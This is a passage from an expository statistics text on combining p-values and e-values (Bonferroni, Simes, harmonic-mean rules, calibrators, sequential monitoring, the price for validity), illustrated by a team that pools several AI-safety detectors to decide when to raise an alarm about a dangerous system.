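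As with Fisher's method, validity on average over safe systems isn't enough to justify multiplying. Suppose one safe system in ten has a harmless quirk that gives it an e-value of 5.5 every week, and the other nine get 0.5. The average weekly e-value over safe systems is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. But a system that scores 5.5 one week will score 5.5 again the next. After two weeks its product is about 30, and the team raises a false alarm on 10% of safe systems. The average of that system's weekly e-values stays at 5.5.

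If all the e-values are at least 1, no rule that is valid for independent e-values can return more than their product. But one small e-value can greatly reduce the product, and one e-value of 0 makes it 0 whatever the others are. Intermediate rules average the products of all pairs, triples, or sets of four e-values. They are valid for independent or sequential e-values.

| Rule | Result for 40, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.5 | Result if the last e-value is 0 |
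|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| Average product of two | 47.7 | 45.2 |
| Average product of three | 151.3 | 128.7 |
| Average product of four | 344.7 | 216 |
| Product of all five | 540 | 0 |

### Using partial knowledge of the dependence

Wang considers several kinds of partial knowledge about dependence, between full independence and no knowledge at all. If two e-values have zero or negative correlation whenever the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of their product is then at most 1, so the product is also an e-value. If this holds for all ten pairs of detectors, the team can average the ten pairwise products. The average is 47.7 in the example, which justifies an alarm at the 5% level.

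The team can also allow for some positive correlation if it knows an upper limit for it. Suppose the product of any two e-values has an expected value of at most s for a safe system. Dividing the average product by s then gives a valid e-value, and 47.7/s is at least 20 as long as s is at most 2.38. Unlike the corrected Stouffer method, this doesn't assume normal distributions, but the team still needs evidence for the limit.

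If the e-values are exchangeable, the team can average the first one, the first two and so on, and reject if any of these averages reaches 20. If the team has to shuffle the e-values to make them exchangeable, the rule rejects in the example only when the 40 comes first or second, which has a 40% chance of happening.

### Monitoring over time

A team that monitors a system for weeks can combine the two operations by multiplying each monitor's weekly e-values and then averaging the running products across monitors. In the invented example below, each weekly e-value is fair given everything that happened before.

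| Week | Monitor A | Monitor B | Running product, A | Running product, B | Average of the running products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.75 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 24 | 0.6 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 48 | 0.72 | 24.4 |

The average passes 20 in week 4, and the team can raise the alarm immediately, without having chosen that week in advance. Given the record so far, next week's average has an expected value no higher than this week's, so no rule for when to stop can raise the expected value above 1.

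This bounds the false alarm rate over the whole period. Suppose the team stops when the average reaches 20, or at the end of the period if it never does. The value at that point is an e-value, so by Markov's inequality it is at least 20 with probability at most 5%, however long the period is. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. Ordinary tests lack this guarantee. For example, a two-sided normal test at the 5% level, repeated on all the data so far after each of five equal batches, raises a false alarm about 14% of the time.

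The team could also average the two monitors each week and multiply the weekly averages, which amounts to redistributing the money equally every week. This is also valid, but in the table it reaches only 11.8 by week 4, because half the money goes to the weaker monitor each week. Redistribution works better when the strong evidence moves between monitors. If two monitors' e-values alternate between 4 and 0.5, with one at 4 whenever the other is at 0.5, each running product is 4 after four weeks, and so is their average. The weekly average is always 2.25, so the product of the four weekly averages is 25.6.

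Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, study how quickly such tests detect a fault in a machine-learning system. They monitor k streams of data, such as a medical model's errors on different kinds of images, and test whether the model works as intended on all of them. They multiply e-values over time within each stream and compare four ways of combining the running products: the largest divided by k (Bonferroni's rule), their average, their product, and a balanced rule that takes the mean of the average and the product. The table shows the leading terms of their upper bounds on the expected time to detection when k is large and the significance level a is small.

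| Rule across streams | One faulty stream | All streams faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | ln(1/a) + ln k | ln(1/a) + ln k |
| Average | ln(1/a) + ln k | ln(1/a) |
| Product | ln(1/a) + k ln k | (1/k) × ln(1/a) |
| Balanced | ln(1/a) + ln k | (1/k) × ln(1/a) |

The average is never slower than Bonferroni's rule, since the sum of the running products is at least the largest of them. In simulations with 250 streams at the 1% level, the average and Bonferroni's rule were fastest when 1% of the streams were faulty, and the product had not rejected after 1,000 steps. When 75% were faulty, the product and the balanced rule usually rejected within 50 steps, before the average and Bonferroni's rule did. Bharti and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical image model tested on ten groups of images. The product and the balanced rule were fastest when the model was biased on eight groups, and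 the average and Bonferroni's rule were fastest after a correction left bias in only one group.

However, the product across streams requires the streams to be independent, and so does the balanced rule, which puts half its weight on the product. Five detectors run on the same transcripts don't produce independent streams, so of the four rules only the average and Bonferroni's remain safe.

### All monitors must share one record

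The guarantee for the average also depends on what the team knows when it decides to stop. Each monitor's next e-value must be fair given the past results of all the monitors and anything else the team uses to decide when to stop.

Suppose monitor A's value is 1 today, and tomorrow a coin flip will change it to 2 or 0. This bet is fair to anyone who has seen only A's past. Monitor B's value stays at 1, but its log shows today how the coin will land. A team that reads both logs can stop today if A is about to fall and continue if it is about to rise. A's value when the team stops is then 1 or 2 with equal probability, so its expected value is 1.5, and the average of the two monitors has an expected value of 1.25. Each monitor is valid when the decision to stop depends only on its own log, but the average at this team's stopping time isn't an e-value.

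Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, show that this happens with existing methods. A filtration is a growing record of information. They consider two tests of whether a sequence of zeros and ones is independent and identically distributed. One test is valid for someone who sees the whole sequence, and the other only for someone who sees certain p-values computed from it. They simulated 10,000 sequences for which the null hypothesis was true and stopped each one at the first run of five zeros. The mean value of the second test when stopped was 1.39, above the limit of 1, and that of the first test was 0.25. With equal weights, the average of the two tests has a mean of 0.82, which is within the limit. The mean would exceed 1 if the second test had more than about two thirds of the weight, and even with equal weights it is not guaranteed to stay within the limit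 under other stopping rules.

To fix this, they take the test with the narrower record and replace its e-value with a function of M, the highest value that e-value has reached so far. One such function is √M − 1, which turns a maximum of 100 into 9 and requires a maximum of 441 to reach 20. Choe and Ramdas prefer a function that does better for very large values, but it turns 100 into only 4.5. They prove that, in a certain sense, an adjustment of this kind is necessary.

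If the team only needs a test at a fixed level, there is a simpler solution. Ville's inequality limits the probability that a monitor ever reaches a threshold, no matter who is watching or when they stop. With five monitors on separate records, the team can raise the alarm when any of them reaches 100. On a safe system, each monitor reaches 100 with probability at most 1%, so by the union bound the false alarm rate is at most 5%. Averaging all five after the square-root adjustment is stricter, because the average can reach 20 only if at least one monitor has reached 441.

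### What an averaged likelihood ratio means

By Bayes's rule, the odds that a system is dangerous after seeing the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the joint likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of all five outputs together for a dangerous system, divided by their probability together for a safe one. Suppose one system in a hundred is dangerous, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. If the five outputs are independent for both kinds of system, the joint likelihood ratio is the product of the five individual ratios, 540, and the probability of danger rises to 85%. Using their average, 10.2, instead would give 9%.

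If the outputs are dependent, neither the average nor the product of their likelihood ratios may equal the joint likelihood ratio. For example, if two detectors each show red with probability 0.1 for a safe system and 0.4 for a dangerous one, each red light has a likelihood ratio of 4. When both lights are red, the average is 4 and the product is 16, but the joint likelihood ratio depends on how often the two lights are red together for each kind of system.

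| Both red, safe system | Both red, dangerous system | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability of danger, from a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.16 (independent) | 16 | 13.9% |
| 0.10 (copies) | 0.40 (copies) | 4 | 3.9% |
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 400 | 80% |

In the fourth row, two red lights are evidence of safety, because safe systems usually trigger both detectors or neither, while dangerous ones usually trigger only one. The average is 4 in every row, including this one, so it can overstate the joint likelihood ratio. It is still a valid e-value, because an e-value only needs an expected value of at most 1 when the system is safe.

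If the null hypothesis is a single distribution, the average of the five likelihood ratios is itself the likelihood ratio of all five outputs for a rather artificial alternative. Under this alternative, one detector chosen at random produces an output from its distribution for dangerous systems, and the other four outputs occur as they would in a safe system, given that output. Real danger would probably affect several detectors, but the average of 10.2 measures the evidence for a scenario in which only one responds.

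The average does belong in Bayes's rule in one case, when all five likelihood ratios come from the same data and null distribution and each tests for a different kind of danger. The average is then the likelihood ratio for the claim that one of the five kinds is present, with each equally likely. A team that accepts these assumptions can multiply its prior odds by the average.

The team can apply Bayes's rule to the alarm instead of to the e-value. If the average reaches 20 for at most 5% of safe systems and for 60% of dangerous ones, an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by at least 0.6/0.05 = 12. From a prior of 1%, the probability of danger after an alarm is then at least about 11%, regardless of how the detectors depend on one another.

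## How every good p-value rule passes through e-values

Vovk and colleagues prove that Bonferroni's rule works by turning p-values into e-values, averaging them, and turning the average back into a p-value. They prove the same for essentially every worst-case valid rule that cannot be improved. These rules use a conversion designed for the level of the test. A team that follows the same steps with the obvious conversion gets a much weaker result than Bonferroni's rule gives.

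### Calibrators

A calibrator is a nonnegative decreasing function f for which the area under the graph from 0 to 1 is at most 1. If a p-value is uniform under the null hypothesis, the expected value of f(p) equals this area, so f(p) is an e-value. Some p-values, such as those from the test with 20 harmful requests, tend to be larger than uniform ones. Because f is decreasing, this can only lower the expected value, so f(p) is still an e-value.

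The function 1/p is not a calibrator, because the area under it is infinite. A standard family of calibrators uses a gentler curve:

f(p) = k × p^(k−1), for a number k between 0 and 1.

The area under this curve from 0 to p is p^k, so the total area is 1. With a small k, most of that area lies at very small p-values. For the first probe's p-value of 0.003, the e-value is 1.6 with k = 0.9, 9.1 with k = 0.5, and 21.1 with k = 0.17.

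No choice of k gives more than 21.1 for this p-value. In general, if p is below 1/e, the best choice is k = −1/ln p, which gives a maximum of 1/(−e × p × ln p). This is the Vovk–Sellke bound on the evidence a p-value can provide within this family. For p = 0.05, the bound is 2.46.

The bound is not itself an e-value, because the best k depends on the p-value and the bettor must choose k beforehand. The area under the bound is also infinite, which is impossible for an e-value. With u = −ln p, the area between p = 0 and p = 1/e is 1/e times the integral of 1/u from 1 to infinity, which diverges.

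An analyst who doesn't want to choose one k can average the calibrators evenly over all k between 0 and 1. Since an average of e-values is an e-value, this gives another valid calibrator, (1 − p + p ln p)/(p × (ln p)²). It turns p = 0.003 into an e-value of 9.7, slightly more than k = 0.5 gives and less than half of the bound.

### The loss on a round trip

With k = 0.5, the calibrator is 1/(2√p), and the five danger signals become e-values of 9.13, 3.54, 2.50, 1.67 and 0.91. Their average is 3.55. One over an e-value is a valid p-value, so the combined p-value is 1/3.55, or about 0.28. Bonferroni's rule gives 0.015 for the same signals.

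Averaging explains only part of this loss. The first probe's p-value of 0.003 becomes an e-value of 9.1, which converts back to a p-value of 0.11 even before averaging. With this calibrator, a single p-value must be 0.000625 or less to convert back to 0.05 or less. A different k doesn't solve the problem. Even if the team used the Vovk–Sellke bound for every signal, which isn't a valid e-value because it picks the best k after seeing each p-value, the average would be 6.3 and the combined p-value 0.16.

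Every calibrator has this weakness. Since f is decreasing, its value is at least f(p) everywhere between 0 and p, so the area under it there is at least p × f(p). The total area is at most 1, so f(p) is at most 1/p, and converting back never gives less than the original p-value. It gives exactly the original p-value only if the calibrator is the all-or-nothing ticket from section 1, constant at 1/p up to p and zero beyond it. A calibrator can therefore avoid the loss at only one p-value, which the analyst must choose in advance.

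Vovk and colleagues also show that any formula for turning several p-values into an e-value that is valid whatever the dependence gives at most a weighted average of calibrated p-values. A team that wants an e-value from its p-values therefore has no better method than such an average. It can avoid the loss only by changing what it requires of the e-value.

### A separate bet for each level

A team that tests only at the 5% level just needs to know whether the average e-value reaches 20, so it can give positive e-values only to p-values below 0.05. To test at level a, the team applies the calibrator to p/a instead of p and divides the result by a. This squeezes the graph into the range from 0 to a and makes it 1/a times as tall, so the area under it doesn't change. P-values above a get an e-value of 0.

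By Markov's inequality, the team can reject when the average of these e-values reaches 1/a. The two factors of 1/a cancel, so the condition is

average of f(p/a) over the K p-values ≥ 1.

The combined p-value is the smallest a for which this holds. With k = 0.5, the combined p-value for the danger signals is 0.09 instead of 0.28, using the same calibrator and data.

If the rule rejects at one level, it also rejects at every higher level, so a computer can find the combined p-value without a special formula by testing a = 0.5 and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. Twenty halvings locate it to within one millionth.

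This construction gives a worst-case valid rule for every calibrator. Vovk and colleagues prove the converse for rules that scale with their inputs, meaning that halving all the p-values halves the result. Every admissible rule of this kind comes from calibrators through this construction, in general with a separate calibrator and weight for each p-value. If the rule is also symmetric, one calibrator is enough. All the worst-case valid rules in section 3 scale with their inputs until the result reaches 1.

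The proof starts from the set of results for which a rule rejects at level a. Suppose we assign a non-negative function to each p-value so that the functions add up to at least 1 whenever the rule rejects. By Markov's inequality, the false alarm rate is then at most the total area under the functions. By a duality theorem from optimal transport, the smallest possible total area equals the worst-case false alarm rate, which is exactly a for an admissible rule.

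There are therefore functions with total area a that add up to at least 1 whenever the rule rejects. A second rule that rejects whenever these functions add up to at least 1 is valid by Markov's inequality, and it rejects whenever the first rule does. Since the first rule cannot be improved, the two must be the same. After rescaling, the functions are the calibrators.

Each level has its own e-value in this construction, so the combined p-value isn't one over a single e-value. A team that needs an e-value, for example to average with another team's, must fix the level first. For the danger signals, Bonferroni's p-value of 0.015 justifies rejection at 2%. But its e-value for the 5% level is exactly 20, which is enough to reject at 5% but not at 2%, where 50 is required.

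### Deriving Bonferroni's rule and twice the mean

Bonferroni's rule uses the calibrator that equals K for p-values up to 1/K and 0 above that. At level a, a signal gets the value K if its p-value is at most a/K and 0 otherwise, so the average over the K signals reaches 1 if at least one of them gets K. With five signals at the 5% level, the cutoff is 0.01. The first probe's p-value of 0.003 is below the cutoff, so it gets the value 5, and the other four get 0. The average is 1, so the team rejects.

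The twice-the-mean rule comes from the function 2 − 2p, which also has area 1. The average of 2 − 2p/a over the p-values is 2 minus 2/a times their mean, so it is at least 1 exactly when twice the mean is at most a. Likewise, the function −ln p gives the rule based on e times the geometric mean.

Under Bonferroni's rule, one signal can contribute the whole amount needed for rejection. Under the twice-the-mean rule, a signal contributes at most 2, so with five signals, rejection requires at least three p-values below a.

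### Waste in the older rules

The function 2 − 2p isn't quite a calibrator, because it is negative when its argument is above 1. At the 5% level, the rule-based monitor's p-value of 0.30 gives an argument of 0.30/0.05 = 6. The function's value is then 2 − 2 × 6 = −10, which cancels everything the other signals contribute. Replacing negative values with zero leaves the area under the function between 0 and 1 unchanged, so the new rule is still valid, and it rejects whenever the old one does. For the danger signals, the combined p-value falls from 0.181 to 0.102.

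The gain can be much larger. For four p-values of 0.0001 and one of 1, twice the mean is 0.40. Setting the negative terms to zero lowers the combined p-value to 0.00027, which is also smaller than Bonferroni's 0.0005.

An admissible rule that scales never loses power in this way. At level a, it treats every p-value above a as 1, so the second probe's 0.09 and the monitor's 0.30 have the same effect at the 5% level. Giving a signal a value above K is also wasteful, because a value of K from one signal already raises the average to 1. The area above K can be used elsewhere.

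Vovk and colleagues use these ideas to improve the scaled averages. The table shows the effect on the five danger signals.

| Rule | Original result | Improved result |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.015 | no improvement possible |
| Hommel | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Harmonic mean × 3.56 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Geometric mean × e | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | 0.181 | 0.102 |

They prove that the improved harmonic and geometric rules are admissible for three or more p-values. They suspect the same of the improved arithmetic mean but could not prove it.

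The grid harmonic rule is an improved version of Hommel's rule. Section 3 proved a bound for Simes's rule by dividing a range of p-values into five bands and giving each p-value in the mth band a score of 1/m. If that range runs from 0 to a/2.28, the same argument shows that a safe system's total score reaches 1 with probability at most a. Hommel's rule rejects only when the total reaches 1, but it sometimes fails to reject even then. The grid harmonic rule rejects whenever the total reaches 1, so it is also valid and rejects more often. Its calibrator is K times the score.

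Suppose the five p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Hommel's rule gives 0.114. The grid harmonic rule gives 0.076, because at that level the scores of the three smallest p-values are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5, which add up to just over 1. This is one third less than Hommel's value, the largest reduction possible with five p-values. Bonferroni's rule gives 0.05, so neither rule is a good choice for so few signals.

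The largest possible reduction from this improvement grows with the number of p-values K, roughly like ln K, which is about the size of Hommel's correction factor. For some sets of p-values, the grid harmonic rule therefore comes close to Simes's value, the lower limit for all symmetric valid rules. By contrast, the improved harmonic mean can lower the original result by up to 34% with five p-values, but the possible gain disappears as K grows.

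Vovk and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a million normal test statistics. A thousand of them had means shifted by five standard deviations, and the correlation between nearly all pairs was 0.9. Bonferroni's and Hommel's rules had the least power. The grid harmonic rule did somewhat better than the two versions of the harmonic mean, which were almost indistinguishable. Results were similar at lower correlations, except that Bonferroni's rule did better.

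No symmetric valid rule improves on the grid harmonic rule. If K is not prime, the grid harmonic rule is admissible, so no asymmetric valid rule improves on it either. For two p-values, an asymmetric rule does improve on it. The grid harmonic rule gives the smaller of 3 times the lower p-value and 1.5 times the higher one. The rule from section 3, which takes the smaller of 3p₁ and 1.5p₂, never gives a larger result, and gives a smaller one whenever p₂ is the lower p-value and the result is below 1. An asymmetric improvement also exists for three p-values, but Vovk and colleagues don't know whether one exists for every prime K.

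The theorem also makes new rules easy to find, because any function with an area of at most 1 gives one. Gasparin and colleagues start from a calibrator close to 1/p, capped at K, and obtain a simple factor for the harmonic mean, ln K + ln ln K + 2. For 100 p-values this factor is 8.13, while the exact factor is 7.46 and the older formula e ln K gives 12.5.

### P-values from repeated data splits

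Analysts often use half of the data to choose a test and the other half to carry it out, so that the choice cannot bias the result. The p-value then depends on how the data were split, a problem that some statisticians call the p-value lottery. The usual remedy is to repeat the procedure with several splits and combine the p-values. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* describes 3 to 10 splits as typical for large applications and combines the results with Rüger's and Hommel's rules.

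These rules allow for any dependence, but *Multiple-Splitting Projection Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2021) proves that p-values from repeated splits are exchangeable, as defined in section 3. Gasparin and colleagues use this fact to strengthen the rules. In section 5, a team with exchangeable e-values could reject if the average of the first k e-values reached 20 for any k. The same test works for the e-values that represent a p-value rule at a given level.

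*Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities* (Ramdas and Manole, 2023) proves the inequality behind this test. Suppose we take the running averages in reverse order, starting with the average of all five e-values and dropping the last one each time. Because the e-values are exchangeable, each one still included is equally likely to be dropped next, so the expected value of the next average equals the current average. In this order the averages form a fair game, and by Ville's inequality the chance that any of them reaches 20 is at most 5%.

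The strengthened version of the twice-the-mean rule is twice the smallest running mean. Suppose five splits give p-values of 0.02, 0.01, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.08, in that order. The running means are 0.02, 0.015, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04, so the original rule gives 0.08 and the strengthened rule gives 0.03. The geometric and harmonic mean rules can be strengthened in a similar way. Bonferroni's rule does not improve, because the smallest running minimum is the overall minimum.

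If the same five p-values had come in the reverse order, the smallest running mean would be 0.04 and the result would be 0.08 again. Gasparin and colleagues show that this dependence on order is unavoidable. A symmetric rule that is valid for exchangeable p-values is valid under any dependence, because randomly shuffling the p-values makes them exchangeable without changing the rule's result. A symmetric rule therefore cannot benefit from exchangeability, so the factor of 2 for the mean cannot be lowered.

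The analyst also doesn't have to fix the number of splits in advance and can keep splitting until the result stabilizes. Adding another p-value never increases the combined result, and the false alarm rate stays at or below the level however long the analyst continues. *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023) uses the same inequality to show that a sequential procedure of this kind controls the false alarm rate for both p-values and e-values. With Hommel's rule and the harmonic mean, however, the analyst must choose the number of splits first, because their calibrators depend on K.

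Gasparin and colleagues simulated combining 100 exchangeable p-values at the 5% level, with a pairwise correlation between the test statistics of either 0.01 or 0.81. All the rules kept the false alarm rate at or below 5%. The exchangeable versions of twice the median and twice the mean had clearly more power than the originals at both correlations. When the correlation changed from 0.81 to 0.01, the ranking of the exchangeable rules almost reversed, and Bonferroni's rule became one of the better ones.

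*Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) handles repeated splits differently, by recomputing the average p-value on subsamples of the data to estimate how it behaves. This requires the raw data, not only the p-values. *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (Cella, 2026) extends the worst-case and exchangeable rules from single p-values to curves that assign a p-value-like number to every candidate value of an unknown quantity.

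### A random threshold

As section 1 showed, a test based on an e-value usually leaves part of the permitted false alarm rate unused. Ramdas and Manole recover this part by randomizing the rejection threshold. The analyst draws U uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the data, and rejects when the e-value is at least U/a instead of 1/a.

If the e-value is E, the analyst rejects when U is at most aE, which happens with probability aE, or with certainty if aE is above 1. The false alarm rate is therefore at most a times the expected value of E, which is at most a. Since U is never above 1, the test always rejects when the ordinary test does. The five likelihood ratios in section 5 average 10.2, so at the 5% level the test rejects with probability 51%.

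For p-value rules, the random draw U replaces the 1 in the condition for rejection. Twice the mean becomes 2/(2 − U) times the mean, so the threshold for the mean is a random number between a/2 and a. The test therefore rejects whenever the fixed threshold a/2 would, unlike the randomized test in section 3, whose threshold ranged from 0 to 2a. If the team also sets negative payments to 0, the payments for the danger signals at the 5% level are 1.88, 1.20, 0.40, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.70, so the test rejects with probability 70%, whereas the version without randomness doesn't reject. Bonferroni's rule gains nothing, because its average payment is either 0 or at least 1.

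In Gasparin and colleagues' simulations, randomisation and exchangeability gave very similar gains for twice the median, but randomisation gave the larger gain for twice the mean. The case of perfect dependence, where all the p-values are copies of one result, suggests why. Every running mean is then the same, so exchangeability doesn't help, and twice the mean has a false alarm rate of 2.5% at the 5% level. Randomisation raises the rate to 3.75%, which closes half the gap to 5%. For twice the median, each copy's e-value is either 2 or 0, so neither method helps.

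### Should a verdict depend on a random draw?

A random threshold can lead two teams with the same evidence to different verdicts, and it is easy to abuse. A team that keeps redrawing the threshold until it rejects will eventually reject with any e-value above 0. Shuffling p-values that aren't exchangeable has the same drawbacks. If the team puts the five danger signals in random order and uses twice the smallest running mean of their p-values, it rejects at the 5% level for 47% of the possible orders.

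Ramdas and Manole discuss this objection and the possibility of using randomness that is already in the data. Suppose an e-value does not depend on the order of the transcripts, and every order is equally likely under the null hypothesis. U can then be computed from the order. Anyone who repeats the analysis on the same record gets the same verdict, and nobody can draw a new U. But the verdict still depends on the order of the transcripts, which has no bearing on whether the system is safe.

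Gasparin and colleagues allow a p-value that is independent of all the others to replace the random draw U, so that U also carries evidence. The other p-values can depend on one another in any way. Suppose the rule-based monitor were independent of the other four signals. The team would set U to the monitor's p-value, 0.30, and apply the randomised version of twice the mean, without negative payments, to the other four. The combined p-value would be 0.0075, compared with 0.053 if the monitor's p-value had been 0.9. A low p-value from the monitor therefore strengthens the case for an alarm. But the monitor examined the same longer tasks as two of the other detectors, so the team can't assume this independence.

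A team can also report the probability of rejection without drawing U. At level a, this probability is aE, capped at 1. Anyone who knows a can recover the e-value from any probability below 1, so this amounts to reporting the e-value and leaving the decision open.

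## How much power the guarantee costs

A rule needs a lower threshold to be valid under any dependence than it would if the analyst knew how the p-values were related. Chen and colleagues measure this with the price for validity, which is the threshold allowed under a stated dependence divided by the worst-case valid threshold. The price is 1 when the two thresholds are equal and 5 when the worst-case threshold is five times lower.

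### Reading the price

Bonferroni's rule combines 50 p-values at the 1% level by comparing the smallest with 0.01/50 = 0.0002, a threshold that is valid under any dependence. If the p-values were known to be independent, the threshold could be 1 − 0.99^(1/50) = 0.000201, about 1.005 times as large. If they were known to be 50 copies of one result, the smallest would be an ordinary p-value and the threshold could be 0.01, which is 50 times as large.

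The table shows the prices at the 1% level. The mean with r = −4 belongs to the family in section 3 and is a compromise between Bonferroni's rule and the harmonic mean.

| Rule | 50 p-values, independent | 50 p-values, copies | 400 p-values, independent | 400 p-values, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 1.005 | 50 | 1.005 | 400 |
| Mean with r = −4 | 1.34 | 25.1 | 1.34 | 119 |
| Simes | 4.50 | 4.50 | 6.57 | 6.57 |
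| Cauchy | 6.63 | 6.63 | 9.06 | 9.06 |
| Harmonic mean | 6.66 | 6.63 | 9.12 | 9.07 |
| Geometric mean | 69.9 | 2.72 | 88.7 | 2.72 |

The guarantee reduces Bonferroni's power very little if the tests are independent and a lot if they are copies of each other. It has the opposite effect on the geometric mean. The Simes, Cauchy and harmonic rules lose a moderate amount of power in both cases, so Chen and colleagues suggest using one of them with its worst-case threshold when the assumed dependence might be slightly wrong.

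The table's prices for the harmonic mean under independence are too high. Chen and colleagues prove that the harmonic mean's threshold for independent p-values is below the significance level, so its price must be lower than for copies, but the table lists a higher one. The table's figures match an approximation that is accurate only at very small levels. With the adjusted cutoff from section 4, the price for 50 independent p-values is about 6.1 at the 1% level and about 4.9 at the 5% level, where the table gives 6.79.

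If a team uses the threshold for a stated dependence and is wrong about the dependence, the highest possible false alarm rate is the price times the level, for any rule that scales with its inputs. At a level of 1%, Simes's rule on 50 p-values without a correction can have a false alarm rate of up to 4.5%. For the geometric mean of 50 p-values, the threshold under independence is 0.257, and the rate can reach 70% if the p-values are dependent.

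For the geometric mean, the ratio of the threshold for independent p-values to the worst-case threshold depends strongly on the significance level. With 50 p-values, the ratio is 15.7 at the 5% level and 5,416 at the 0.01% level, because the worst-case threshold falls by a factor of 500 between those levels while the threshold for independent p-values only falls from 0.29 to 0.20. The ratios for the other methods hardly change.

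### Why three of the prices grow like ln K

For Simes's rule to be valid under any dependence, its combined p-value must be multiplied by exactly Hommel's factor, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, where K is the number of p-values. Doubling K adds about ln 2, or 0.69, to the factor, so it rises from 4.50 for 50 p-values to 5.19 for 100, 5.88 for 200 and 6.57 for 400.

In the worst-case construction from section 3, runs with exactly m small p-values add a/m to the false alarm rate. Runs with 26 to 50 small p-values therefore add about as much as runs with 13 to 25, so each doubling of K adds about the same amount.

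The harmonic mean's worst-case factor grows like ln K because the method adds up reciprocals. For a uniform p-value, the range from 0.001 to 0.002 contributes as much to the expected value of 1/p as the range from 0.002 to 0.004, because the area under 1/p is ln 2 in both. At level a, the range from a/K to a contributes ln K. Values below roughly a/K add little more, because a single one is enough to reject. The Cauchy test behaves the same way because its transform of a small p-value is close to 1/(πp). For the geometric mean, the expected logarithm of a uniform p-value is finite, so the worst-case factor stays near e however many p-values there are.

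The factors in section 3 grow exactly as ln K only in the limit, so dividing the threshold by ln K isn't enough. With 50 p-values at the 1% level, the harmonic mean's worst-case false alarm rate would be about 1.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing by 1.7 × ln K for 100 or more p-values.

### From thresholds to power

The power lost at a given price depends on how strong the real effect is. The loss is easy to calculate for 50 copies of a one-sided z-test, because they behave like a single test. The table gives the power at the 1% level when the effect shifts the test statistic by three or five standard deviations.

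| Rule with its worst-case threshold | Price | Threshold for the common p-value | Power, shift of 3 | Power, shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (the team knows they are copies) | 1 | 0.01 | 75% | 99.6% |
| Geometric mean | 2.72 | 0.0037 | 63% | 99.0% |
| Simes | 4.50 | 0.0022 | 56% | 98.4% |
| Harmonic mean | 6.63 | 0.0015 | 51% | 97.9% |
| Bonferroni | 50 | 0.0002 | 29% | 92.8% |

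The harmonic mean's correction factor of 6.63 lowers power by 24 percentage points against the weaker effect and by less than two points against the stronger one. Bonferroni's correction factor is more than seven times as large, but the method still detects the stronger effect 93% of the time.

### Power lost compared with what?

The power lost by requiring the guarantee also depends on which test we compare with. That test might use the true dependence, or it might assume independence even though the results are correlated.

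Suppose ten one-sided z-tests each have a real effect of two standard deviations, and every pair of test statistics is jointly normal with correlation 0.5. The level is 1%.

| Test | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer's method with the true correlation | 1% | 64.4% |
| Smallest p-value, with a threshold set for the true correlation | 1% | 52.5% |
| Bonferroni's rule | 0.8% | 49.5% |
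| Stouffer's method assuming independence | 16% | 95.6% |

Not knowing the correlation lowers power by 15 points. Bonferroni's rule has that much less power than the test that assumes independence when that test uses the correct threshold, which gives it a power of 64.4%. With the threshold derived under independence, the difference is 46 points, but much of the test's power then comes from rejecting too easily, since it raises 16 times as many false alarms as its nominal level allows.

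Only 3 of these 15 points come from the stricter threshold. A team that knew the correlation could reject when the smallest p-value is at most 0.00122 instead of 0.001, so the price for validity here is 1.22. The other 12 points come from looking only at the smallest p-value when all ten tests have the same effect. The price for validity compares two thresholds for the same formula, so it doesn't count what the team could gain from a better formula.

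This gain can be much larger. Suppose 50 test statistics are almost perfectly correlated and only one of them has a real effect. The other 49 p-values will be nearly equal, and that one will be clearly lower. A team that knew the correlation could treat this gap as strong evidence, because all 50 p-values would be nearly equal if there were no effect. None of the rules in the table uses the gap, and they treat the other 49 p-values as separate results with little evidence.

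If the ten tests in the example were independent, Stouffer's method would have a power above 99.9% and Bonferroni's rule 77%. The difference of about 23 points would then be a real loss of power, even though Bonferroni's price for validity would be close to 1.

### Simulations with 50 and 200 tests

Chen and colleagues simulated one-sided z-tests at the 1% level, with 15,000 runs for each setting. Each test statistic combined its own noise with a random factor shared by all the tests. The weight ρ on the shared factor ranged from 0, where the tests are independent, to 1, where the test statistics are identical if there are no real effects. The correlation between two test statistics is ρ², so a weight of 0.5 means a correlation of only 0.25.

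| Scenario | 50 tests | 200 tests |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | No real effects | No real effects |
| A few strong signals | 1 test shifted by 4 standard deviations | 4 tests shifted by 4 |
| Sparse signals | 5 tests shifted by 3 | 20 tests shifted by 3 |
| Many weak signals | All 50 shifted by 2 | All 200 shifted by 2 |

They applied each of the six rules in the price table with its worst-case threshold and with its thresholds for independent and perfectly dependent p-values. They plotted the results as curves and described the main patterns.

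With the worst-case thresholds, every rule kept its false alarm rate below 1%, as the theory guarantees. Bonferroni's rule, the harmonic mean, the Cauchy test and Simes's rule had good power. Chen and colleagues don't include the geometric mean or the mean with r = −4 among the rules with good power.

The other thresholds gave mixed results when there was no signal:

- Simes's rule had the correct false alarm rate at every correlation. This agrees with a 1998 proof by Sanat Sarkar, which covers normal test statistics with non-negative correlations.
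- The uncorrected harmonic mean and Cauchy test performed similarly, and their rates could rise above 1%.
- The geometric mean with its threshold for independence failed as the correlation increased. The false alarm rate rose quickly.
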